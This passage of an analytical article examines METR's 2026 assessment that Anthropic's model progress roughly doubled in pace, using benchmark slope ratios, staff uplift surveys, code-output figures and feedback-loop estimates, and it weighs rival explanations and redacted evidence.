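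Finding no excess would be even harder to interpret. Faster research could produce better general methods that raise every skill equally. Even a strong loop would then leave the two slope ratios the same, so the test can detect a loop only if it raises AI research skills more than other skills.

The test also needs a lot of data, because it compares four slopes, one before and one after the break for each skill. Assuming errors of 1.5 points and 12 scores a year, as in the earlier power calculation, the smallest excess it has an 80% chance of detecting with one year of scores on each side of the break is 8.4 points a year, more than half the usual pace of 15. Two years on each side reduce that minimum to 3.0 points, and averaging five independent pairs of skills with one year on each side reduces it to 3.8. Errors that affect both of a model's scores equally would cancel out, making the test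 more sensitive.

Adding pairs is quicker, especially for a laboratory, which could also test its internal models to fill the gaps between public releases.

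## Benchmark scores that include unreleased models

Laboratories build more models than they release, and their staff can use a new model before anyone outside tests it. A record that includes these models has more data points, and the most recent ones matter most for detecting an acceleration. METR obtained such a record from Anthropic in autumn 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

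### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved about two and a half full-time people and fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces METR's list of the data, which includes benchmark scores for internal models, training compute, staff numbers, past gains in algorithmic efficiency and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so its calculations rely on tests that Anthropic ran.

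Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

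That is a plausible reason, but outsiders can examine little besides the benchmark trend. Publishing everything might still not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them.

METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions. These disclosures make the report more credible, but they can't replace the missing evidence.

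### Two lines through Anthropic's scores

The published case uses Anthropic's index, the AECI, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable to scores on Epoch AI's index.

The most recent points are three unreleased models codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October 2026. To put them on the same timeline as released models, METR used the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. If old models were instead dated by public release and new ones by internal availability two months before release, a year of progress would seem to take ten months, so the pace would look 20% faster than it was.

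METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a reader who redrew METR's graph, puts the later trend at 29 points a year. Combined with METR's ratio, that implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. At those rates, Anthropic would have made as much progress in one year as in the previous two. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR making the same comparison.

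The interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

The assumption matters so much because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the statistical fit depends more on the assumed difficulty of the few tasks that the newest models still fail. A different assumption can stretch or compress the top of the scale. Compressing the part above the October 2025 level by about 40% would reduce a ratio of 1.9 to 1.1.

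METR's overall judgement therefore has a wider range than its main fit. It thinks the pace on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but would not be surprised if the speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Some members of the team disagreed with the central estimate. METR had not initially expected a large acceleration, because it thought diminishing returns and the dependence on compute made one unlikely. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

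### Was the earlier pace unusually slow?

A slope ratio can be high because recent progress is fast or because earlier progress was slow. If the earlier pace had been 18 points a year instead of 15, the same recent pace would give a ratio of 1.6. METR lists an unusually slow period at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case some of the later rise was the scores catching up with those abilities. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, which would make comparing their scores misleading.

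Public scores suggest that the baseline accounts for some of the difference. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year between early 2024 and late 2025, while the best models from all laboratories gained about 15.5 over a similar period. Raising Anthropic's earlier pace by the same proportion would reduce the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.6, roughly halfway to 1.4. This correction is only rough because the two indexes use different benchmarks.

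The pooled ratio is the better measure of whether the whole industry sped up in late 2025. The ratio for Anthropic alone is more relevant to whether AI sped up research at Anthropic, because it compares the company with its own past. But if Anthropic was simply catching up with its rivals, this comparison would exaggerate the effect of AI.

### How the ratio changed during 2026

The first estimates came with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and they depended almost entirely on where the analyst put the break in the trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a ratio of 1.86) if the break is at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a ratio of 4.28) if it is at Opus 4.6.

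The second version is almost useless as a measure of a trend because it relies on two models released two months apart. If each score has a random error of 1.5 points, the slope between them has a standard error of about 13 points a year. Even the ratio of 1.86 depended heavily on Mythos Preview, which was the last point and far above the others.

Later estimates appeared in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models. The table shows how they compare with METR's.

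| Estimate | Ratio | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 | Mythos Preview is the last point |
| Claude Mythos Preview, break at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 | Two models in two months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | Published in September |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Lacks the newest internal models |
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | Adds the newest internal models |
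| METR, all developers | 1.4 | Adds other laboratories' models |

According to Infobae, METR says its figure is 1.9 rather than 1.7 because it had data on newer, unreleased models. The increase therefore doesn't mean that progress sped up between the two reports. The estimates are also averages over the whole period since the break, so a change in the latest pace would affect them only gradually.

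### One jump at Mythos

Some readers attributed the whole acceleration to Mythos Preview, which could have scored well because it was unusually large. A level shift caused by model size would not require a feedback loop.

The score of Opus 4.7, the next model Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, supported this view. Anthropic fitted a line to its best models up to Opus 4.6 and found that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above the line. If AI had greatly accelerated all of Anthropic's research by then, Opus 4.7 should have benefited as well.

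In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, published in May, the AI critic Marcus pointed to a graph by Ramez Naam on which Mythos was not far off the trend in the broader ECI. Marcus also credited much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and software that checks a model's work. A company can add such tools without making the underlying model much more capable, so they could cause a jump in scores on their own. However, Marcus's argument doesn't explain why scores kept rising quickly afterwards.

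The following table compares three paths from October 2025. All three start at an assumed pace of 15 points a year. The second and third include a 6-point jump after six months, when Mythos Preview appeared. The third then continues at 1.63 times the original pace, for reasons given below.

| Points gained after | 6 months, including any jump | 1 year | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change to 29 a year | 14.5 | 29.0 | 43.5 |
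| One jump, then 15 a year | 13.5 | 21.0 | 28.5 |
| One jump, then 24.5 a year | 13.5 | 25.7 | 38.0 |

In April 2026, the path for a lasting change of slope and the path for a single jump were only a point apart, so Mythos Preview's score could not have shown which one Anthropic was on. By October, the path for a lasting change was 8 points ahead, much more than the likely error in one score.

A single jump should also make the slope ratio fall over time. In the table's second row, the average pace since the break is 1.8 times the old pace immediately after the jump and 1.4 times after a year. The published ratios fell at first, from 1.86 to about 1.5, although the second figure was a minimum. They then rose to 1.7 and 1.9 as new models arrived, which a jump alone doesn't explain.

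Zvi considers the one-jump reading defensible for public models but not once internal models are included. Brinsa reports that METR found a lasting change more plausible after seeing the newer unreleased models. This is the clearest benefit of including unreleased models, since scores from released models alone could have supported either reading for several more months.

### A jump and a steeper slope

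Both readings can be partly right. dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit METR's data but finds that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. If the new slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview became available, to give researchers time to benefit from it, the ratio of new slope to old is 1.69.

After a year, the table's mixed path is only 3.3 points below the path for a lasting change to 29 points a year, a gap about twice the assumed error in one score. Scores from several models could distinguish the paths, but the recent scores may not be independent. dprkay notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and infers that each pair came from the same pretrained model. The scores within a pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new pace. Two versions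 of one model share most of its strengths and weaknesses, so they provide less evidence about a trend than two separately developed models would.

Anthropic's smaller models complicate the comparison further. dprkay's line without Mythos models rises 34.8 points a year, while the line for Mythos models rises 27 to 29. At those rates, the lines would soon cross. dprkay suggests that the smaller models are catching up through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, a jump in the largest models could look like a lasting change of slope among the smaller ones until they caught up. However, Opus 5.5 and Model 3 are already close to the Mythos line, so distillation is probably only part of the explanation.

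A ratio of 1.6 instead of 1.9 would still be a large acceleration. AI could have contributed to it, because the jump and the steeper slope can have different causes.

### Why METR ruled out training compute

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had access to Anthropic's compute records, so it could compare growth before and after October 2025 directly, but Anthropic redacted much of the detail.

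Even without those records, the claim is plausible. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of about 4.5 ECI points per doubling of training compute, an extra 14 points a year would need about 3.1 extra doublings a year. If Anthropic's compute had been growing fourfold a year, that growth would have had to increase to about 35-fold a year. The relationship may differ on the AECI, but an increase close to that size would be hard to miss in internal records.

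The finding doesn't rule out every compute-based explanation. dprkay suggests that METR may only mean that compute wasn't doubling faster than before, which could still allow for an unusually large training run. But if Mythos Preview's compute was on trend, dprkay reasons, Opus 4.7 and its successor Opus 4.8 must have been well below it. That would explain why Opus 4.7 advanced so little and weaken the inference that research wasn't yet accelerating.

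METR's statement also doesn't cover compute for experiments, which could have helped Anthropic find better methods.

### Why METR credits AI with most of the acceleration

METR estimates that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. This is a subjective judgement that METR calls substantially uncertain. METR based it on the benchmark trend, the evidence against compute as an explanation, interviews and surveys of staff, and material that Anthropic redacted.

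The interviews suggest how AI could have had this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now tried far more of them. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, but they described early signs that it might soon.

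Even if training compute is ruled out, factors other than AI could explain the acceleration. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause, and by dprkay's count, two of the eleven quoted researchers mentioned it. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI. As with compute, the question is whether the number of research staff began growing faster.

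The timing makes the 80% estimate harder to interpret. METR thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. Opus 4.5, which appeared that November, could not have accelerated most of its own development, and earlier models probably helped less.

If the pace had instead risen evenly from 15 points a year in October 2025, it would have had to reach 43 a year later, or 2.9 times the old pace, to average 29 over that year. METR would not be surprised by a ratio near 3, but its central estimate for October 2026 is about 2. If that estimate is right, much of the acceleration must have come early, as a jump or a sudden change of slope. This fits a non-AI cause better than a feedback loop that grew gradually.

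If AI then came to account for 80% of an acceleration that stayed about the same size, the original causes must have faded as AI's contribution grew. This could happen if those causes included a new training method whose gains soon slowed. If the original causes instead remained and AI added to them, the pace kept rising.

dprkay favours the second account and suggests that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached double the old pace only recently. METR also mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen further in recent months as a reason its estimate might be too low. By the earlier power calculation, though, a year of scores is too short to tell a pace that kept rising from one that had settled at a higher level.

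### A delayed effect of reasoning training

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount, but not until late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why this later acceleration couldn't be the same effect of large-scale reasoning training, delayed by a year.

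This account fits several facts. Each company appears to have sped up once, and the pace of improvement in the industry's best score hasn't doubled twice in a row. The later acceleration appears in Epoch AI's ordinary index, so it isn't just a product of Anthropic's internal tests. The account would also explain why adding other developers reduces METR's ratio, since OpenAI's faster progress would already be part of the earlier trend.

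METR's finding on compute does not rule out this explanation, because reinforcement learning can take a rapidly growing share of training compute while the total grows at its usual rate. METR saw data on both, but outsiders can't check how their growth changed around October 2025 because of the redactions.

Anthropic had adopted reasoning training well before its late-2025 acceleration. For this training to explain the acceleration, the company would have had to delay scaling it up or later find a much better way to use it. Epoch AI also estimates that rapid scaling from a low base lasts less than a year. If Anthropic started from such a base in October 2025, its progress should have begun to slow by the time METR finished its work, but the newest internal models show no clear slowdown.

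That is moderate evidence against the hypothesis of a purely delayed reasoning boom. It isn't decisive, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted longer than the simplest version of the low-base argument predicted. The hypothesis and METR's attribution could both be partly correct if reasoning training caused much of the initial acceleration and help from AI then kept progress from slowing.

### From benchmark tasks to research progress

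The gains that METR measured may not carry over fully to everyday research. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of tasks from OpenAI's own research that its models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict.

His evidence concerns a different company, and he says Anthropic hasn't released comparably detailed data, so his evidence can't show that Anthropic's research failed to accelerate. It does give a reason to expect a smaller gain on open-ended work than on the AECI. METR's warning about easily checked tasks supports this expectation, but METR also notes that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

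A laboratory's continued progress also depends on bottlenecks that a capability index doesn't measure. METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion because its understanding of several bottlenecks changed as it received more information. The absence of an obvious bottleneck makes further acceleration possible, but it doesn't show that feedback is strong enough to sustain it.

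### Anthropic's threshold of two

The ratio matters in practice because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing risks from more capable models. The policy's early warning of dramatic acceleration is a doubling in the pace of progress that is attributable to AI. A doubling caused mostly by hiring or a new training method wouldn't count in full.

The company's earlier attempts to assess this risk relied partly on a staff survey. In May, METR (2026) found that the case in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and lack of detail. It also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating all of it.

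In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a value above 2 plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate a ratio of 1.97 for one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

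METR examined the August report separately in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment quoted by Zvi, writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

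The two central estimates in METR's November assessment imply that AI alone has not quite doubled the pace. If the pace is twice what it was and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. Using the benchmark ratio of 1.9 instead gives about 1.7. With the same 80% share, the total ratio would have to be 2.25 for AI alone to double the pace.

| Total pace relative to the old rate | Pace with only AI's 80% share of the increase |
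|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 2.25 | 2.0 |
| 3.0 | 2.6 |

The threshold is well inside METR's range of plausible values, so "probably close" is easier to defend than "crossed" or "not crossed". The answer also depends on the baseline, because a ratio measured from October 2025 leaves out the help AI was already giving researchers before then. If AI had already made research 10% faster by that date, a further speedup of 1.8 times would bring the total speedup to about 2.0 times.

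McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic could make METR's conclusions easier to check without describing its training methods. For example, it could publish how fast its training compute, reinforcement-learning compute and research staff grew after October 2025, each relative to its earlier growth rate.

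## Direct measures of AI's contribution to AI research

A capability index records the combined effect of better algorithms, more compute and more staff. Measuring each link in the feedback loop separately can show which of them changed. If people discover a better training method, algorithms improve, but an extra point of capability is no more useful to researchers than before. If a company doubles its budget, its research inputs grow, but the amount AI helps doesn't change. A feedback loop requires better models to make research more productive, and a laboratory can test for that even in a year when its scores rise at a constant rate.

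### Three factors in the research loop

Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of the research loop as a product of three elasticities:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency)

The product is the same ratio as Burtsev's R, so without loops through revenue, acceleration sustains itself when it is above 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Effort combines staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. For example, if staff grows 2.5-fold a year, experiment compute grows 3.3-fold a year and a lab spends equally on both, effort grows about 2.9-fold a year. This method works only while efficiency grows at a fairly steady rate, so a strong feedback loop would make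 it less reliable.

Cunningham and colleagues use the relationship between training compute and ECI scores to estimate how strongly capability responds to efficiency. They assume that doubling efficiency is worth as much as doubling compute. On the exponential scale described earlier, the response is about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points.

They have almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so they calculate how large the response would have to be to meet the condition. In their calibration, efficiency and research effort each roughly triple every year, which makes the return to research 1. The response must then be at least 1/6.5, or 0.154, so each ECI point must raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made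 its research 15% more productive.

### The 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual response, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4 by 16 gives 0.087, or about 9% per point. Multiplying this by 6.5 gives a product of 0.56.

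The product leaves out the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. If that effect is 0.4, as in the earlier example, the full feedback strength would be about 0.74.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure is also for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. In a note on the paper, METR researchers Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

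| Changed assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 42% | 9% | 0.21 |
| Research effort doubles each year | 10% | 9% | 0.89 |
| Staff are twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Staff work counts for 55% of research | 15% | 5% | 0.31 |

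Published estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year for small pretraining runs to tenfold for the whole training process. Tenfold growth would put the loop above the threshold, but it fits poorly with public scores. With a response of 6.5, it would add 15 ECI points a year and fourfold compute growth would add another 9, for a total of 24, far above the 14 points a year in Epoch AI's record. Lowering the response to 3.8 brings the total down to 14 but also reduces the product to 0.69.

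The 9% is also an average, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the earlier ones. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points made staff 1.4 times as productive and the other 8 raised that to 4 times. Each later point would then have raised productivity by about 13%, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising, so their estimate doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

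The response can also be estimated from spending. Based on research from 2023, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that one ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI researchers of the previous quality. If a laboratory spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI, each point would raise research effort by only 1.5% to 3%. Even at the top of the range, the laboratory would have to spend about half its budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold. This calculation assumes that laboratories divide their budgets efficiently and that the old estimates still hold. Outsiders can't do it without knowing what share of the budget goes to running AI.

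### Does Anthropic's doubled pace change the answer?

METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is compatible with a product below 1. Such a product rules out only acceleration that continues without growth in outside inputs, and Anthropic's staff and compute kept growing.

Suppose growth in outside inputs alone would produce 15 points of progress a year, and the product is 0.5. The better models speed up research enough to add 7.5 points a year. The extra progress adds another 3.75, and so on. The total approaches 30 points a year and then stops rising. In general, this model multiplies the original pace by

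1 / (1 − product)

If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, METR's central estimate implies that AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast, which gives a product of 0.44 in the formula. With the same share, the low and high ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3 times the old pace, give about 0.2 and 0.6. METR's finding is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate and can be explained without self-sustaining acceleration.

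However, these values could be too low. The extra progress takes time to build up because each round requires new research and a new model. If Anthropic's pace is still rising, the product is higher than the formula gives and could be above 1. Counting the help AI gave before October 2025 would also raise the product, while a larger role for hiring or a new training method would lower it.

### A controlled trial and a survey

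Uplift is how many times faster research goes with AI help than without it. The most reliable way to measure it is to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes how METR did this in 2025 with 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The developers listed real tasks they needed to do, from fixing bugs to adding features. When METR allowed AI, most used the coding tool Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

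The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had sped them up by 20%. They estimated their speed with AI at about 1.2 times normal, when it was actually 0.84 times normal, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.4. Correcting for the same error would reduce a reported fourfold uplift to 2.8-fold. Anthropic's staff may judge more accurately because they have more practice with AI, but even the experienced developers in this trial got the direction of the effect wrong.

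The slowdown is weak evidence about current models. By February 2026, METR had newer data on how AI affects developers' speed and was using it to improve its assessments of AI research. That May, METR (2026) published a survey in which technical workers estimated how AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median reported speed-up was threefold, but the median reported increase in value was 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on the question.

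METR expected speed to overstate value, since someone who uses AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take may not need the other nine. On one question about value, respondents estimated that AI brought a 1.3-fold increase in March 2025 and a 2-fold increase in March 2026, and they predicted a 2.5-fold increase for March 2027. The best ECI score rose about 14 points between March 2025 and March 2026, so the rise from 1.3 to 2 comes to about 3% per point and a product of 0.2. These figures are only a rough guide to AI laboratories, since the survey covered technical workers more broadly. METR also had tentative reasons to think the answers were too high.

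### Staff estimates at Anthropic

The fourfold estimate comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. They compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they could have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some low-value extra work. Anthropic still expects the true uplift to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases.

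By October, staff using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from informal Slack polls and interviews. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain in individual productivity is not the same as faster progress for the company.

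Research also needs compute, which partly explains the difference. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that, if compute stays the same, the overall pace of research might rise roughly as the labour speed-up to the power of 0.55. A fourfold labour speed-up would then make research 2.1 times as fast, and a 12-fold speed-up would make it 3.9 times as fast. The second figure is well above METR's range for Anthropic, so either staff overestimate their uplift or research has tighter bottlenecks than the formula implies. Under the formula, AI would have to speed up labour about 2.9-fold to make research 1.8 times as fast.

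People can also become bottlenecks. Anthropic found that code review became a bottleneck as engineers produced more code, and that staff had many more new ideas and projects than the company could pursue.

Some of the extra work isn't AI research. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold in Anthropic's API, the service that lets other software use its models. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. However, Anthropic says this work wouldn't otherwise have happened, so the time saved is weak evidence of how much sooner the next model will arrive.

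### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's code records provide a measure that doesn't rely on anyone's memory. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. (Another passage in the article that reports this figure compares output with 2021–2025.) Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. If the share was exactly 80%, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times an engineer's total output in 2024. Engineers wrote less than that themselves, because the remainder includes some of Claude's code that Anthropic's system missed and code generated automatically by other software.

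Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR researcher Thomas Kwa has tried to estimate how much research it could represent. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with coding, that new code is as useful per line as old code, and that researchers now divide their time to produce the most research.

The result depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work, such as planning experiments. The table shows three cases in which code output would be eight times as high.

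| Can code replace other work? | Speed-up in coding | Time spent coding | Total research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly | 23-fold | 17% | 2.7-fold |
| Partly | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8-fold |
| Almost completely | About 4-fold | Nearly 100% | Up to 4-fold |

In the first case, coding becomes so fast that researchers spend most of their time on other work. In the last case, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a fourfold speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much code. Total research output more than doubles in all three cases.

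Kwa's model accounts well for bottlenecks in a researcher's time, but it can't measure whether the code is useful. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who had tasks both with and without AI wrote an estimated 1.83 times as much code on the tasks where AI was allowed, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. If that extra code had little value, dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.83 would leave 4.4 times as much useful code, and the model's middle case would give a research uplift of 2.1. If half the remaining code also had little value, the uplift would fall to about 1.5.

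Wordier code probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times the old level over the next two quarters. Kwa's best estimate of the uplift from coding agents is about 2.5, although some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. That uplift would make overall research about 1.7 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula.

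### How much research does Claude lead?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures AI's role more directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. They may overstate Claude's role, but a constant bias can't explain the rise. A rater that wrongly credited Claude with leading 10% of human-led work would have produced a February figure of at least 10%, not under 1%. A change in the rater or in the kinds of work it rated could still inflate the trend. Anthropic could check for this by having the same model rate old and new work in random order, with the dates removed, and comparing a sample of its ratings with human ratings.

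The share also doesn't directly measure how much faster research has become. If the work Claude leads used to take up 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, the other 74% would remain, so research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would have to come from AI's help with work that people lead. This is consistent with Anthropic's staff telling METR that AI mainly assists researchers.

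According to Zvi, Benjamin Todd projected from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. The date depends heavily on the assumed curve. If the share of work that Claude leads keeps rising by about 25 percentage points every six months, it passes half in February 2027. If the odds that Claude leads a piece of work keep growing at the same percentage rate instead, the share passes half in October 2026.

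METR's expenditure horizon measures what extra spending on autonomous research buys. It is the amount of money at which AI agents and people achieve the same improvement. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test on code for training NanoGPT, a small language model, in which human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Agents found the first improvements more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one task, so it may not apply to other research, but it shows how a laboratory could spend much more on AI agents without getting much more research.

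### The survey behind Anthropic's February risk report

Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy, so its February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the survey in detail.

The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as those who thought it was below 1%.

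Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR had no evidence of strong pressure, but pointed out that following up only with people who gave high answers could bias the results. The survey also told employees that Anthropic would use it to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

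Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports of such automation after months of public use. For future surveys, it recommended recruiting more respondents, wording questions neutrally, and either adding an option below 1% or letting people give any percentage.

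### Data that laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that would improve their estimates. The table gives the main items.

| Data | What it would help measure |
|---|---|
| Training compute for each model since 2024, including reasoning training | Growth in algorithmic efficiency |
| Efficiency gains in small and large training runs | Whether better algorithms are worth the same at every scale |
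| Spending on staff, data, experiments and running AI | Growth in research effort and AI's share of it |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | How much hiring contributed |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Whether higher spending bought more research |
| Share of technical advances produced by AI | AI's direct contribution |
| AI's results on real training problems | Whether benchmark gains carry over to research |

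Laboratories could publish many of these figures as growth rates or percentages, and give the most sensitive ones only to outside auditors or government officials.

Experiments would provide better evidence of how research progress responds to changes in labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving teams different amounts of each, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

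One proposed measure of the benefits of extra capability is a randomised trial in which a laboratory assigns an older model to some tasks and a newer one to others. If completion times typically vary by a factor of two in either direction, detecting a 15% gain from a one-point difference in capability would take about 320 tasks per group. If the models were five points apart, with the same gain per point, about 13 tasks per group would be enough. The tasks would need to include waiting for compute, reviewing code and deciding what to try next, or the trial would measure the speed of individual work instead of the speed of research.

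## Takeoff models compared with the record

Takeoff models are quantitative models of how capability grows once AI does a share of AI research. Researchers use them to estimate how fast this feedback loop should run, without most of the data they would need on each step of the loop. Only the models' predictions for the years before full automation can be checked now, although most readers turn to them for the date of superintelligence.

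### Three models with little to check so far

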